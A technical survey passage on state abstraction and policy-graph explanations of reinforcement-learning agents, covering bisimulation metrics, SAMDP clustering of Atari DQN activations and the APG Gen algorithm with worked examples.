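Agarwal and colleagues tested the policy similarity metric, which is based on actions, on a game in which the agent must jump at a precise distance from an obstacle. Across versions of the game with obstacles in different places, the reward-based distance is zero between states equally far from the start, even though the right actions differ. The policy similarity metric is zero between states equally far from the obstacle, which determines when to jump. They trained on 18 of 286 versions, using each distance to teach a network which images belong together. When the training versions were spread widely over the range, the network solved 87.0% of the unseen versions with the policy similarity metric and 23.1% with the reward-based distance. The experiment shows that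 the reward-based distance groups the wrong states in practice, although it measured generalization, not explanation.

They also prove a guarantee for copying actions from one version of a task to another. If a policy copies each state's action from its closest match in the other version, its total discounted disagreement with the optimal policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between the starting state and its match. For γ = 0.9, that factor is 19 and the disagreement cannot exceed 10, so the guarantee is informative only for distances below about 0.53.

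### Abstraction theory in 2026

Three papers from 2026 extend this theory, each relaxing a different assumption. In the first, Rosas no longer fixes the level of detail in advance. Values computed on a merged model have some error from not solving the model fully and some from merging. Rosas proves that the total error is at most the sum of the two parts divided by 1 − γ, and measures the merging error with a distance of the kind Ferns and colleagues introduced. This suggests starting with a coarse model and refining it once the solving error has fallen to the size of the merging error, since further work on the coarse model would then gain little.

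Rosas uses ideas from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, to get a continuous range of models. Each state has a probability of belonging to each group, and a parameter sets how much information about states and actions the model keeps. On three small tasks, the model first produced an optimal policy when it kept the equivalent of 32% of the state-action pairs (Four Rooms), 16% (Taxi) and 13% (DoorKey, in which the agent needs a key to reach the goal). Exact bisimulation could not merge any states in these tasks. Most of the reduction came from merging states in Four Rooms and from merging actions in Taxi.

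Rosas also checked whether the groups were interpretable. In a task about keeping a ring of computers running, the groups mostly reflected how many computers were down and how failures clustered among neighbors. Rosas tested at most seven computers and left applying the method to deep network interpretability for future work.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Topology-Aware State Abstraction with Tangle Cores for Markov Decision Processes*, drop the rule that a state belongs to only one group, so a doorway can belong to both of the rooms it connects. They build a graph of recorded transitions and look for densely connected regions that only a few states link to the rest of the graph.

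Their argument for overlap also applies to policy graphs. Suppose a doorway accounts for 5% of the visits to a room's node, and the agent leaves the room from the doorway 90% of the time and never from anywhere else. The edge out of the room then has a probability of only 4.5%, far below the 90% at the doorway. If the doorway instead has weighted membership in both rooms, the model can match the true probability of leaving from it, provided that this lies between the probabilities for the two rooms.

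In a maze of nine rooms and 196 states, Shihab and colleagues kept 99.2% of the optimal return with nine overlapping groups. The best non-overlapping method needed 85 groups for a similar return, and grouping by bisimulation distance needed 157. In a navigation task with several goals, forcing each doorway into a single room cut the return from 97.1% to 89.3%. They elsewhere report 99.1%, rather than 97.1%, for the overlapping version of this task, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. On a chain of 100 states without bottlenecks, their method produced 94 groups and bisimulation produced eight, so which method needs fewer groups depends on the shape of the environment. These tests measure how well a planner does with the groups, not how well the groups describe a trained agent.

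Zhang and colleagues study which properties survive abstraction. They prove that if the map from states to groups preserves the dynamics exactly, safety conditions, value functions and distances carry over to the abstract model without a new proof for each. They also show how to turn a yes-or-no equivalence into a distance, for example by replacing "and" with addition and "almost surely" with an average. If the replacements satisfy certain conditions, the distance is zero exactly where the equivalence holds. For policy graphs, one could start from the lossless condition on actions and transitions together and derive the distance needed in the coin-tossing example. The first result is less useful here, because a graph small enough to read rarely preserves the dynamics exactly.

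### What it would take to certify a policy graph

These papers use their distances for planning, transfer and generalization, not to certify a graph that explains a trained agent. Work by Delgrange and colleagues from 2022, which Rosas cites, comes closer because it compresses a trained policy into a smaller abstract model with formal guarantees.

A simple certificate for a policy graph could bound its forecast error. Suppose that for any two states in the same node, the probabilities of moving to each node differ by at most ε in total variation. Each step then adds at most ε to the error, so the forecast of which node the agent will be in after n steps is off by at most nε. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 over ten steps requires an ε below 0.01. For the shuttle robot's two-node graph, ε is 1, because an empty robot never switches to "carrying" from cell 1 and always does from cell 4. This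 makes the bound useless from the first step, even though the graph's fidelity is 100%.

A small distance between states does not guarantee a small ε. Two merged states may lead to nearly identical successors that lie on opposite sides of a border between nodes. The Wasserstein distance between the successors is then tiny, but the edge probabilities differ by 1. Someone building a certified graph would have to check the edges directly, or place the borders where they separate few similar states.

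Checking ε state by state also takes a lot of data. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01 requires about 2,500 visits to the same state, but in a task with millions of states, a recording may contain most of them only once. The check therefore requires a model of the task or an assumption that similar states behave alike.

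## Clustering the activations of Atari agents (2016 to 2017)

The distances in the previous section are hard to compute for an agent that plays a video game from screen images. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) grouped states by the trained network's internal activations, a more convenient measure of similarity, and interpreted the groups by hand. In 2017, an expanded version by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor added the semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP), an automatic method that turns the groups into a graph.

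They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs) trained on three Atari 2600 games: Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. A DQN takes in the last few screen images and estimates an action value, Q(s, a), for every action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The network computes all these values from the activations (outputs) of the 512 units in its last hidden layer.

If two states produced exactly the same activations, the agent would act the same way in both, so merging them could not hide a habit such as turning back when an irrelevant lamp is on. If the activations were only similar, the agent might act differently, since a small difference may be enough to change its choice. A lossless policy graph also requires that merged states lead to the same places, and identical activations do not show this.

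The researchers ran each trained agent and recorded 120,000 game states, with the activations, estimated values, action and reward for each. They reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Then they used t-SNE to draw the states as points on a map.

### How t-SNE draws a map

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), a method designed to place each point near the points that were its neighbors in the original data.

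1. For each pair of points i and j, compute how likely i would be to pick j as its neighbor if closer points had a higher chance:

   p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − x_k‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The algorithm chooses the width σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.
2. Combine the two directions into one similarity, pᵢⱼ = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.
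3. Place the points at random on the map and compute their similarities there with a different formula, in which qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).
4. Move the points step by step to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Placing neighbors far apart on the map increases the mismatch much more than placing distant points close together. Steps 1 and 3 use different formulas because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. The formula in step 3 falls off slowly, reaching 1% of its maximum when two points are 9.9 units apart, whereas exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) would reach 1% at only 2.1 units. The extra distance opens gaps between clusters.

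A t-SNE plot is easy to misread. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) applied t-SNE to two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the plot showed them at about the same size. They also found that distances between well-separated clusters may mean nothing, and that a perplexity of 2 produced striking clumps from pure noise.

The Atari maps in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) used a perplexity of 30. That is within the usual range of 5 to 50, but it gives each of the 120,000 states only about 30 effective neighbors. Many of those neighbors may be moments just before or after the state in the same run, since consecutive screens look much alike. If so, a cluster could partly reflect the continuity of the game rather than a concept the network has learned.

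### Reading the clusters by hand

To find out what the clusters meant, the researchers wrote code for each game that extracted facts from the screen, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level. They colored the map by these facts and by the network's value estimates. Clicking on a point in their viewer showed the game image and a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the estimated value. Users could also step forward and backward through the run.

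They looked especially for clusters with clear entry and exit points, and interpreted these as skills. In reinforcement learning, a skill (or option) consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The agent had learned a good strategy, which is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets above it and keeps hitting bricks from there. Three clusters contain the digging and differ in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished, and all moves to the later clusters passed through a single point on the map. The estimated value rose as the tunnel got deeper.

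Another Breakout cluster came from a bug in the emulator that sometimes let the ball through before the tunnel was complete. The network gave these states high values, as it did for the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the network's representation reflects the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels. This is plausible, but a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks unusual, so the pixels alone might have produced the cluster.

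Coloring the Breakout map by time showed that when only a few bricks were left, the agent repeatedly returned to the same states, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern and hitting none of them.

Pacman has a bonus brick in each corner of the maze, and collecting one makes the ghosts harmless for a short time. The agent collected these bricks in a fixed order, at quite specific times: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. In another cluster, the agent hid from the ghosts in the top left corner.

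The map also showed an effect of reward clipping. DQN training clips every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable across games. Pacman occasionally has a bonus box worth 100 points, but after clipping it is worth no more than an ordinary brick. States with a visible box formed their own cluster, but the network gave them a lower value. Clipping also reduces a bonus brick's 5 points to 1, so the points alone can't explain why the agent went from corner to corner. Protection from the ghosts is a more likely reason.

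Seaquest is the most instructive case because the agent played it badly, scoring about 5,000 points when human experts score about 100,000. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing refills the oxygen if the submarine carries at least one diver; otherwise the player loses a life. The big rewards come only after collecting six divers, and this agent never collected more than two.

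The agent's clusters divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether it had collected a diver. With a diver on board, the agent followed a recognizable refueling routine in which it kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low and then surfaced. It entered this routine at one of two points, depending on how much oxygen was left when it picked up the diver, and always left at the same point. The agent had not learned the routine perfectly, since in one region of the map it surfaced while it still had oxygen to use.

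The network separated states with a collected diver from states without one, but it did not assign a higher value to those with a diver. Saliency maps suggested that it sometimes mistook a diver in the water for an enemy, and the agent shot at the diver. Yet when the agent had no diver on board, it rose toward the surface and stopped just below it. Surfacing completely would have lost the agent a life.

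These observations are compatible, because states of equal value can require different actions, as they did for the shuttle robot with a reward at both ends. So coloring a map by value will miss some of the ways an agent uses a distinction. A cluster shows only that the network represents a distinction. To learn how the agent uses it, one would have to compare the agent's actions on either side, or change the number of divers in the input and see what the agent does.

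Zahavy and colleagues believe that DQNs succeed because they group states into regions in this way, with a specific policy for each. The Seaquest agent counts against this, because it also had distinct clusters and a skill, but its score was about 5% of a human expert's.

### The five stages of a SAMDP

Inspecting a map by hand takes time and experience. The SAMDP automates the grouping and adds transition probabilities. Its name combines the names of two earlier models. An aggregated MDP replaces states with clusters, and a semi-MDP replaces single actions with skills that last several steps. A SAMDP makes both replacements, in five stages.

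1. **Features.** Describe each state by a few numbers. For the Atari games these were the two t-SNE coordinates and the estimated value, each rescaled to the same variance.
2. **Clustering.** Group the states with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats.
3. **Skills.** Treat every move from one cluster to another as a skill. Choosing a skill means choosing the next cluster.
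4. **Inference.** From the recording, estimate how often the agent makes each move, how long it takes and how much discounted reward it brings.
5. **Model selection.** Build many candidate models and keep the one that does best on several criteria.

Ordinary K-means ignores time. The researchers therefore assigned each state together with the w states before it and the w states after it, choosing the center closest to the whole window. This is the same as smoothing the run with a moving average first:

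Σ ‖x_{t+j} − μ‖² = (2w + 1) · ‖x̄ₜ − μ‖² + a term that does not depend on μ

Here j runs from −w to w, μ is a cluster center and x̄ₜ is the average of the window. Suppose two centers lie at 0 and 10, and five consecutive states lie at 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. With w = 2, the window average for the middle state is 1.8, so that state joins the cluster centered at 0 although it is much closer to 10. Smoothing stops the model from switching rapidly between clusters, but it can also hide a real event that lasts only a moment.

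The inference stage removes more detail by ignoring stays shorter than two steps and dropping every move with a probability below 0.1. If the agent made a dangerous turn one time in fifty, the graph would not show it.

A SAMDP does handle time better than the policy graphs described so far. It counts only the moves that leave a cluster, and stores the average length of a stay instead of a loop. For the shuttle robot with the nodes "empty" and "carrying", it correctly gives each move a probability of 1 and a length of four steps, whereas the ordinary two-node graph implied trips of widely varying length. But because a SAMDP stores only the average, it would give the same numbers for a robot that alternated between trips of two and six steps.

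### Choosing among candidate models

Zahavy and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and window sizes from 1 to 7, and ranked the candidates by four criteria.

- **Value error** is the relative difference between the values that the SAMDP implies and the DQN's own estimates, averaged over each cluster.
- **Inertia** is the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centers. Low inertia means compact clusters.
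- **The intensity factor** compares transitions that leave a cluster with transitions that stay inside it. Lower is better. Baram and colleagues use the inverse ratio, for which higher is better.
- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the next cluster is, weighted by cluster size: −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ.

They went down all four rankings together and selected the first candidate to appear in every one. The criteria conflict. In Breakout, a small window gave compact clusters but complicated transitions, while a large window gave simpler transitions but less compact clusters.

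The formula for the SAMDP's values contains an error. The papers print it as v = (I + γᵏP)⁻¹r, where r is the expected reward of a move, k its length and P the matrix of transition probabilities. By the Bellman equation, the value of a cluster is the reward of the next move plus the discounted value of the cluster it leads to:

v = r + γᵏPv, and therefore v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹r

When moves differ in length, each entry of P is multiplied by its own power of γ. For the shuttle robot with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per delivery, the correct formula gives 0.84 on entering "empty" and 1.28 on entering "carrying". The printed formula gives −0.84 for "empty", although the robot never receives a negative reward. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the SAMDP values in the papers' plots are close to the DQN's estimates.

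Even with the right sign, the value error is an imperfect measure. The SAMDP computes the value on entering a cluster, but the comparison averages the DQN's estimates over the whole stay. For the shuttle robot, this mismatch produces a 15% error even when the model and the estimates are both correct. The value is also one of the three features used for clustering, which should make the two sets of values agree more closely.

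### Why the features matter

A small gridworld shows how much the clusters depend on the first stage. An agent travels from a starting point to a ball and back. Its state is its coordinates x and y and a flag b that records whether it has reached the ball. The routes out and back overlap, so clusters based on position mix the two trips and do not match the agent's skills. The five-cell graph of the shuttle robot had the same problem.

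Zahavy and colleagues solved this by changing the coordinates of the return trip. They reflected each of its points (x, y) to (2L − x, y), where L is the width of the maze, and left the outward trip as it was. The routes no longer overlapped, and the clusters matched the skills.

The same trick works on the shuttle robot. With L = 5, the empty states stay at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the carrying states move to 5, 6, 7 and 8. K-means with two clusters then separates the empty states from the carrying states.

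Including the flag as a feature doesn't guarantee that the clusters will reflect it. If the features are the cell number and a flag of 0 or 1, K-means with two clusters separates low-numbered cells from high-numbered ones, because the cell numbers vary much more than the flag. Rescaling both features to the same variance makes K-means separate "empty" from "carrying" instead. This seemingly routine step can therefore determine what the graph explains.

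In the gridworld, a person who already knew the two skills designed the transformation. The claim about DQNs is that training produces a suitable representation without such help. The Atari graphs partly support this claim, since the automatic method recovered most of the structure found by hand in Breakout, including the tunnel digging. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) reported a cluster with one main exit that corresponded to carving the left tunnel. Two other clusters had several exits and confusing average images, which suggests that they combined different situations.

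### Testing the graphs

As a statistical check, the researchers built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model on the evaluation criteria. This rules out pure chance, but random clusters are easy to beat. If each state is assigned at random to one of 20 equal clusters, the agent moves to a different cluster on 95% of steps, and the next cluster is almost unpredictable. Any method that grouped states close together in time would do better, even if its clusters had nothing to do with the agent's skills. A harder test would compare the model with one that clustered raw screen images or the activations of an untrained network.

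The researchers also tested whether the graph contained information about good play. For each cluster, they used the SAMDP to compute which next cluster was expected to lead to the most reward. In most clusters, the agent scored higher in runs where it made the recommended move more often. The recommended moves also matched the agent's moves in its best runs more closely than those in its worst runs.

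In the "eject" experiment, the researchers used the graph to detect failing runs. They built a SAMDP from 100 runs and estimated two sets of transition probabilities, one from the highest-scoring runs and one from the lowest-scoring. They then followed 60 new runs, matching each state to the nearest cluster, and ejected a run when its transitions so far became more probable under the low-scoring set than the high-scoring one. In a real application, control would then pass to a person or another system.

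Baram and colleagues report these average scores:

| Game | All runs | Runs not ejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

They describe the differences as performance gains, but the agent did not play better. The last column compares the runs left after ejection with all runs, so removing bad runs raises the average. If half the Breakout runs had been ejected, for example, the ejected runs would have averaged 186 points. If a person had taken over those runs and done no better than the agent, the overall average would have stayed at 293.

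The experiment shows that the path through the clusters helps to predict a poor result, clearly in Breakout and Seaquest but only slightly in Pacman. This could be useful for monitoring an agent, but a simpler alarm based on the current score or the network's value estimate might work as well without the graph.

### Dependence on the map and on human interpretation

The clusters in the Atari SAMDPs are based mainly on the two coordinates of the t-SNE map. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, advise against this because the clusters can reflect distortions that the map introduced. They recommend clustering the data in more dimensions and using the map only to explore and communicate. Zahavy and colleagues also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but preferred the map because it was fast and gave nice results.

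*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map can show clear clusters when the data has almost none. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p(j | i) by the same factor, so the map stays the same. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 100 between them. Adding 10,000 to each makes the unsquared distances about 100.0 and 100.5, so the clusters have nearly vanished from the data, but the map still shows them clearly.

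This means that the gaps on the map are not evidence of how distinct the groups are. The agreement between clusters and facts such as oxygen level or ball position is better evidence, because those facts come from the game and not from t-SNE. The Atari clusters could still be real, since the exact construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, and the 120,000 game states had only 50 dimensions.

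The maps may also vary between runs, because t-SNE starts from random positions and can reach different solutions. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the maps' quality varied little, but a graph built on the map could still have different nodes each time. Results also vary between networks. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, found that the states of a related agent, a Double DQN playing Ms. Pac-Man, were not easy to separate on a t-SNE map. Their own network learned its cluster centers during training, and later researchers developed this approach further.

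Interpreting the clusters also took human work. A reviewer of the 2016 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML called the process largely manual and noted that related states could be spread over several clusters. The SAMDP makes the clustering automatic, but someone still has to interpret each node, usually from the average of its screen images. Whether such graphs help people understand an agent remained an open question until a later user study.

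Another reviewer wanted the researchers to test their proposed improvements. For example, saliency maps showed that the network's estimates depended on the pixels that display the score. This might explain why Breakout agents did badly on the second screen, which differs from the first only in the score. Training an agent without those pixels would have tested this explanation, but the paper only suggests doing so.

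Zahavy and colleagues warn that a SAMDP is not necessarily Markovian. If the Pacman agent crossed the middle of the maze on its way to each corner, and all the crossings fell into one cluster, the graph would show it choosing among the corners at random, even though it always visits them in the same order.

Randomness in the agent's actions has a similar effect. The recorded agents chose an action at random on 5% of steps, so a skill lasting 20 steps has a 64% chance of including at least one random action. A fork in a SAMDP can therefore mean that the agent varies its behavior, that the cluster merges different situations, or that small random deviations have added up. The edge probabilities are not enough to tell these causes apart, so a reader has to go back to the recorded runs.

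## Building a graph by splitting on important features (2017 to 2019)

Researchers had to interpret the Atari clusters after forming them, because a cluster's definition didn't specify what its states had in common. Two later methods avoid this by defining groups with readable conditions, such as "the robot is carrying a parcel". Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, used such conditions to answer questions about a robot's behavior. Topin and Veloso (2019) used them to build the abstract policy graph (APG), with an algorithm that chooses which conditions separate the nodes.

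### Answering questions about a robot

Hayes and Shah wanted people who work alongside a robot to be able to ask what it does and why. Reading the control code often doesn't help, especially when a statistical method produced the policy. According to Topin and Veloso, an operator using Hayes and Shah's system marks the important variables and functions in the program, and the system learns a model of the robot's behavior from demonstrations. The system also needs predicates, each with a phrase people can understand.

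A person then asks a question in one of a few fixed forms, such as when the robot takes a certain action, what it does in a certain situation, or why it did not do something. The system finds the recorded states the question concerns and writes each as a combination of true and false predicates. Joining these combinations with "or" gives a correct but long formula. Boolean minimization then looks for the shortest formula that is true in all of these states and false in the other recorded ones. A template turns the result into a sentence.

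Suppose someone asks when the shuttle robot moves right. It does so in four states, so the unsimplified answer is "in cell 1 and empty, or in cell 2 and empty, or in cell 3 and empty, or in cell 4 and empty". This reduces to "when empty". The shorter answer also covers an empty robot in cell 5, which is harmless because that state never occurs.

The answer is exact and only two words long, but it leaves out what happens next and how long a trip takes. It also covers only what the person asked about. People may not ask the question that would reveal a fault they don't suspect in the robot, whereas a graph of the whole policy might show the fault anyway. Surveys classify the method differently for this reason. Milani and colleagues place it among explanations of single actions, while McCalmon and colleagues count it as a policy-level explanation.

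Hayes and Shah applied their system to three kinds of controller: hand-written conditional logic, reinforcement learning with a table of values, and deep reinforcement learning. They report that it helped non-experts find faults.

Describing a varied set of states is harder. McCalmon and colleagues used the method to label clusters of states from Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. It produced no explanation for one cluster and only "Cart is moving left" for another. They suspect that one state that contradicts a predicate is enough to remove it from the description, so larger recordings would make the problem worse. Their own method, CAPS, keeps a predicate if it holds in a large enough share of the states.

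### Measuring how much a feature matters

In Hayes and Shah's method, a person has to supply the predicates, and the question determines which states to group. Topin and Veloso also start from given true-or-false features, but they let an algorithm form the groups, which remains unusual. In a survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières (2026) lists five methods that compute abstract states for a policy graph. Three rely on predefined predicates, CAPS uses clustering, and only Topin and Veloso's APG splits states by feature importance.

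Topin and Veloso use the value function to decide which states to merge, because most training methods already produce one. Ideally, they would merge two states if the agent, starting from either one, had about the same chance of taking each action at every later step. But checking this often takes a lot of computation, and it requires knowing the transitions from every state.

To find the features that are associated with differences in value, they use the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM). Zien, Krämer and colleagues introduced FIRM in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009) to explain trained classifiers, but it works for any function that assigns a number to each input, here the value V(s) of a state. For each setting of a feature, FIRM averages the function over all inputs with that setting. The feature's importance is the standard deviation of these averages.

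For a true-or-false feature, let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of states where it is false and true, and q₀ and q₁ the average values of those states. The overall average is p₀q₀ + p₁q₁, so q₀ lies p₁(q₀ − q₁) away from it and q₁ lies p₀(q₀ − q₁) away in the other direction. Squaring these distances and weighting them by p₀ and p₁ gives a variance of p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁)². The importance is therefore

I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

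A negative number means that the value is higher when the feature is true. The algorithm uses only the number's size, not its sign.

One of FIRM's main attractions was that it takes correlations between features into account. Zien and colleagues planted the sequence GATTACA in half of a set of 5,000 artificial DNA strings, usually with one letter changed, and trained a classifier to recognize those strings. Because the classifier relied heavily on shorter fragments, which are more likely to stay intact when a letter is changed, its own weights did not single out GATTACA, but FIRM did.

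This property can mislead when the aim is to explain an agent. Suppose a lamp in the corridor is lit whenever the shuttle robot carries a parcel. Over the robot's eight states, the lamp and the parcel flag have the same importance, even if the robot's network ignores the lamp. A split on the lamp would describe the states correctly but suggest a false reason for the robot's behavior.

### The APG Gen algorithm

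Topin and Veloso call their algorithm APG Gen. It needs a deterministic policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions.

1. Discard any transition in which the current policy would act differently, and group the rest by action.
2. Compute the importance of every feature in every group.
3. Find the group and feature with the largest importance. If it is greater than a threshold ε, split the group into states where the feature is true and states where it is false. Compute the importances in the two new groups, and repeat this step.
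4. When no importance is greater than ε, make each group a node. Count the moves between nodes to get the edge probabilities, and add one more node for the end of a run.

A split makes its feature constant within each new group, so the feature's importance there is zero and it cannot split those groups again. This keeps the running time low. One pass over a group's transitions is enough to compute the importance of all its features, and each transition can go through at most as many splits as there are features. The total time is therefore at most proportional to

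(number of features)² × (number of transitions)

With 15 features and 8,192 transitions, that is about 1.8 million basic operations, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The bound on the number of nodes is much weaker, because n features could in principle split one group into 2ⁿ groups.

The first step ensures that every node contains only states in which the agent takes the same action. The graph therefore predicts the agent's action correctly in every recorded state, even if the threshold is so high that no group is ever split. Any errors on the recorded states are in the edges.

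APG Gen and partition refinement differ mainly in how they split groups. Partition refinement splits a group when its states lead to different places, while APG Gen splits based only on values and uses the destinations afterwards to label the edges. APG Gen does not check that the groups are lumpable.

### A factory with four items

Topin and Veloso invented PrereqWorld, an abstract production task, to test the algorithm. The agent makes items one at a time until it has item 1, and it can hold at most one of each. Some items require others, and making an item uses up each required one with probability 1 − ρ. The agent wastes a step if it tries to make an item it already has or one whose requirements are missing. The reward is 0 for the step that produces item 1 and −1 for every other step.

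Their smallest example has four items and ρ = 0, so making an item always uses up everything it requires. Item 4 requires nothing, item 3 requires item 4, and items 1 and 2 each require items 3 and 4. The agent never needs item 2, but it may start with one. With no discounting, the best policy and its values are as follows.

| Items held | Action | Items held next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | make 4 | 4 | −3 |
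| 4 | make 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | make 4 | 3, 4 | −1 |
| 3, 4 | make 1 | 1 (end) | 0 |
| 2 | make 4 | 2, 4 | −3 |
| 2, 4 | make 3 | 2, 3 | −2 |
| 2, 3 | make 4 | 2, 3, 4 | −1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | make 1 | 1, 2 (end) | 0 |

An agent that starts with nothing makes item 4 twice, because making item 3 uses up the first one.

APG Gen begins with three groups, one for each action the agent takes. In the "make 3" group both states have the value −2, and in the "make 1" group both have the value 0, so there is nothing to split. The "make 4" group has four states, with values −3, −1, −3 and −1. If the recording contains each state once, the importances in this group are

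- item 3: (−3 − (−1)) · √(½ · ½) = −1
- item 2: (−2 − (−2)) · √(½ · ½) = 0

Items 1 and 4 are missing from all four states, so they cannot split the group.

Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest difference in action value between the best action and the second best. In PrereqWorld they take this to be 1, the cost of a wasted step. The size of item 3's importance is exactly 1, which is not greater than the threshold, so the algorithm stops without splitting the group. The finished graph has these edges:

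| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| make 4 | make 3 | 1/2 |
| make 4 | make 1 | 1/2 |
| make 3 | make 4 | 1 |
| make 1 | end | 1 |

The graph shows an agent that makes item 4 and then, half the time, makes item 3 and returns to item 4. It could repeat this loop any number of times. The real agent never makes item 3 twice, and its next action always depends on whether it has item 3. Topin and Veloso mention checking for loops as one use of an APG, so a false loop is a serious error.

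For an agent that starts with nothing, the graph predicts that in half of runs the agent makes item 4 and then item 1, finishing in two steps. The rules of the task forbid this, because item 1 also requires item 3. The graph predicts four steps for a quarter of runs and more than four for the rest. The mean is four steps, which is also the true length of every run that starts with nothing, so the mean would not reveal the error.

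With a threshold just below 1, the algorithm would split the "make 4" group on item 3. The graph would then be a straight line of four nodes (make 4, make 3, make 4, make 1) followed by the end, with every edge at probability 1. This would be an excellent summary because it merges eight states into four without losing anything about the agent's actions or their order, and it correctly leaves out item 2.

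### Why the threshold is too high

Topin and Veloso interpret the importance of a binary feature as the expected change in value when the feature switches from 0 to 1, but this leaves out the factor √(p₀p₁). For example, having item 3 changes the value by 2, though its importance is only 1. A threshold of 1 can therefore miss features that change the value by more than 1.

That factor is the standard deviation of the feature, which is at most ½. APG Gen can therefore miss a difference of up to twice the threshold when the feature is true in half the states, and a larger difference when the feature is rarer. Zien and colleagues correctly describe binary importance as the increase along a fitted line when the feature rises by one standard deviation.

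| Share of states where the feature is true | Largest difference in value missed at ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 |

A fault light that is on in 1% of a group's states could thus lower the expected reward by 10 without causing a split.

The result also depends on how the transitions were collected. If they come from complete runs with random starting states, the agent makes item 4 while holding item 3 three times as often as without it. The importance of item 3 then falls to 2 · √(¼ · ¾) ≈ 0.87, and the graph shows a 25/75 branch instead of 50/50. Transitions saved from training would give another mixture, because the agent visited different states while it was learning.

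One remedy is to compare the difference q₀ − q₁ directly with the threshold. In the four-item task this would split the group, since 2 is greater than 1. However, an average over three or four rare states is unreliable when the value estimates contain errors, and the factor √(p₀p₁) makes splits on such noise less likely. A better rule might require a large difference and a minimum number of states on each side.

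Basing the threshold on the smallest gap in value between the two best actions is also fragile. If the two best actions are equally good in some state, for example because the agent can make two parts in either order, the smallest gap is zero and the algorithm would split on any difference in value. A trained network might have gaps of 0.001 in some states, and the algorithm would then split on almost any difference.

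### What a node's description means

Splitting on features gives each node an exact description. A recorded state belongs to a node if and only if the agent takes the node's action there and the state matches the node on every feature the algorithm used to create the node. Topin and Veloso give the example of an eight-item task in which item 1 requires items 2 and 3. One node contains exactly the states where the agent has items 2 and 3, and the node's action is to make item 1. An operator who knows the rules of the task can see that the agent follows them.

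They go further and claim that the agent ignores changes in any other feature. The four-item task is a counterexample. With the lower threshold, the algorithm creates the first node by grouping on "make 4" and then splitting on item 3. The recorded description is "makes item 4, does not have item 3", which omits whether the agent has item 4. But if an agent with nothing received an item 4, it would make item 3 instead. The algorithm never splits on item 4 because grouping by action has already made it constant within the group.

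The same is true of the eight-item example. An agent with the best policy makes item 1 only when it has items 2 and 3, so neither feature varies within the "make 1" group and neither could have caused a split. The published description presumably lists the features that have the same value throughout the node. This method also works in the four-item task, where the first node becomes "does not have items 3 or 4" (item 1 is also missing, but only because the run ends once the agent has it). In a short recording, though, a feature may be constant only by chance.

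Hayes and Shah's approach would find the missing conditions directly, because it compares the states where the agent takes an action with those where it does not. For the table above, it gives three rules: the agent makes item 4 when item 4 is missing, makes item 3 when it has item 4 but not item 3, and makes item 1 when it has both. These rules would complement the graph, which shows the order of the actions but not the conditions for each one.

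### How the graphs performed

All of Topin and Veloso's tests used randomly generated PrereqWorld tasks, with 100 tasks for each data point. They added requirements at random and kept only tasks in which the agent needed about two actions per item to finish. They computed the policies and values with value iteration, an exact planning method, so none of the tested agents was a neural network.

The first test measured how well APG Gen identifies the features that matter in each state when it has seen only some of the states. Each task had 15 items and therefore 32,768 states. With transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, APG Gen correctly classified over 93% of the features as important or unimportant. With 80%, it classified 98.7% correctly, whether or not the task involved chance. Topin and Veloso believe the remaining errors come from the order in which the algorithm makes its splits.

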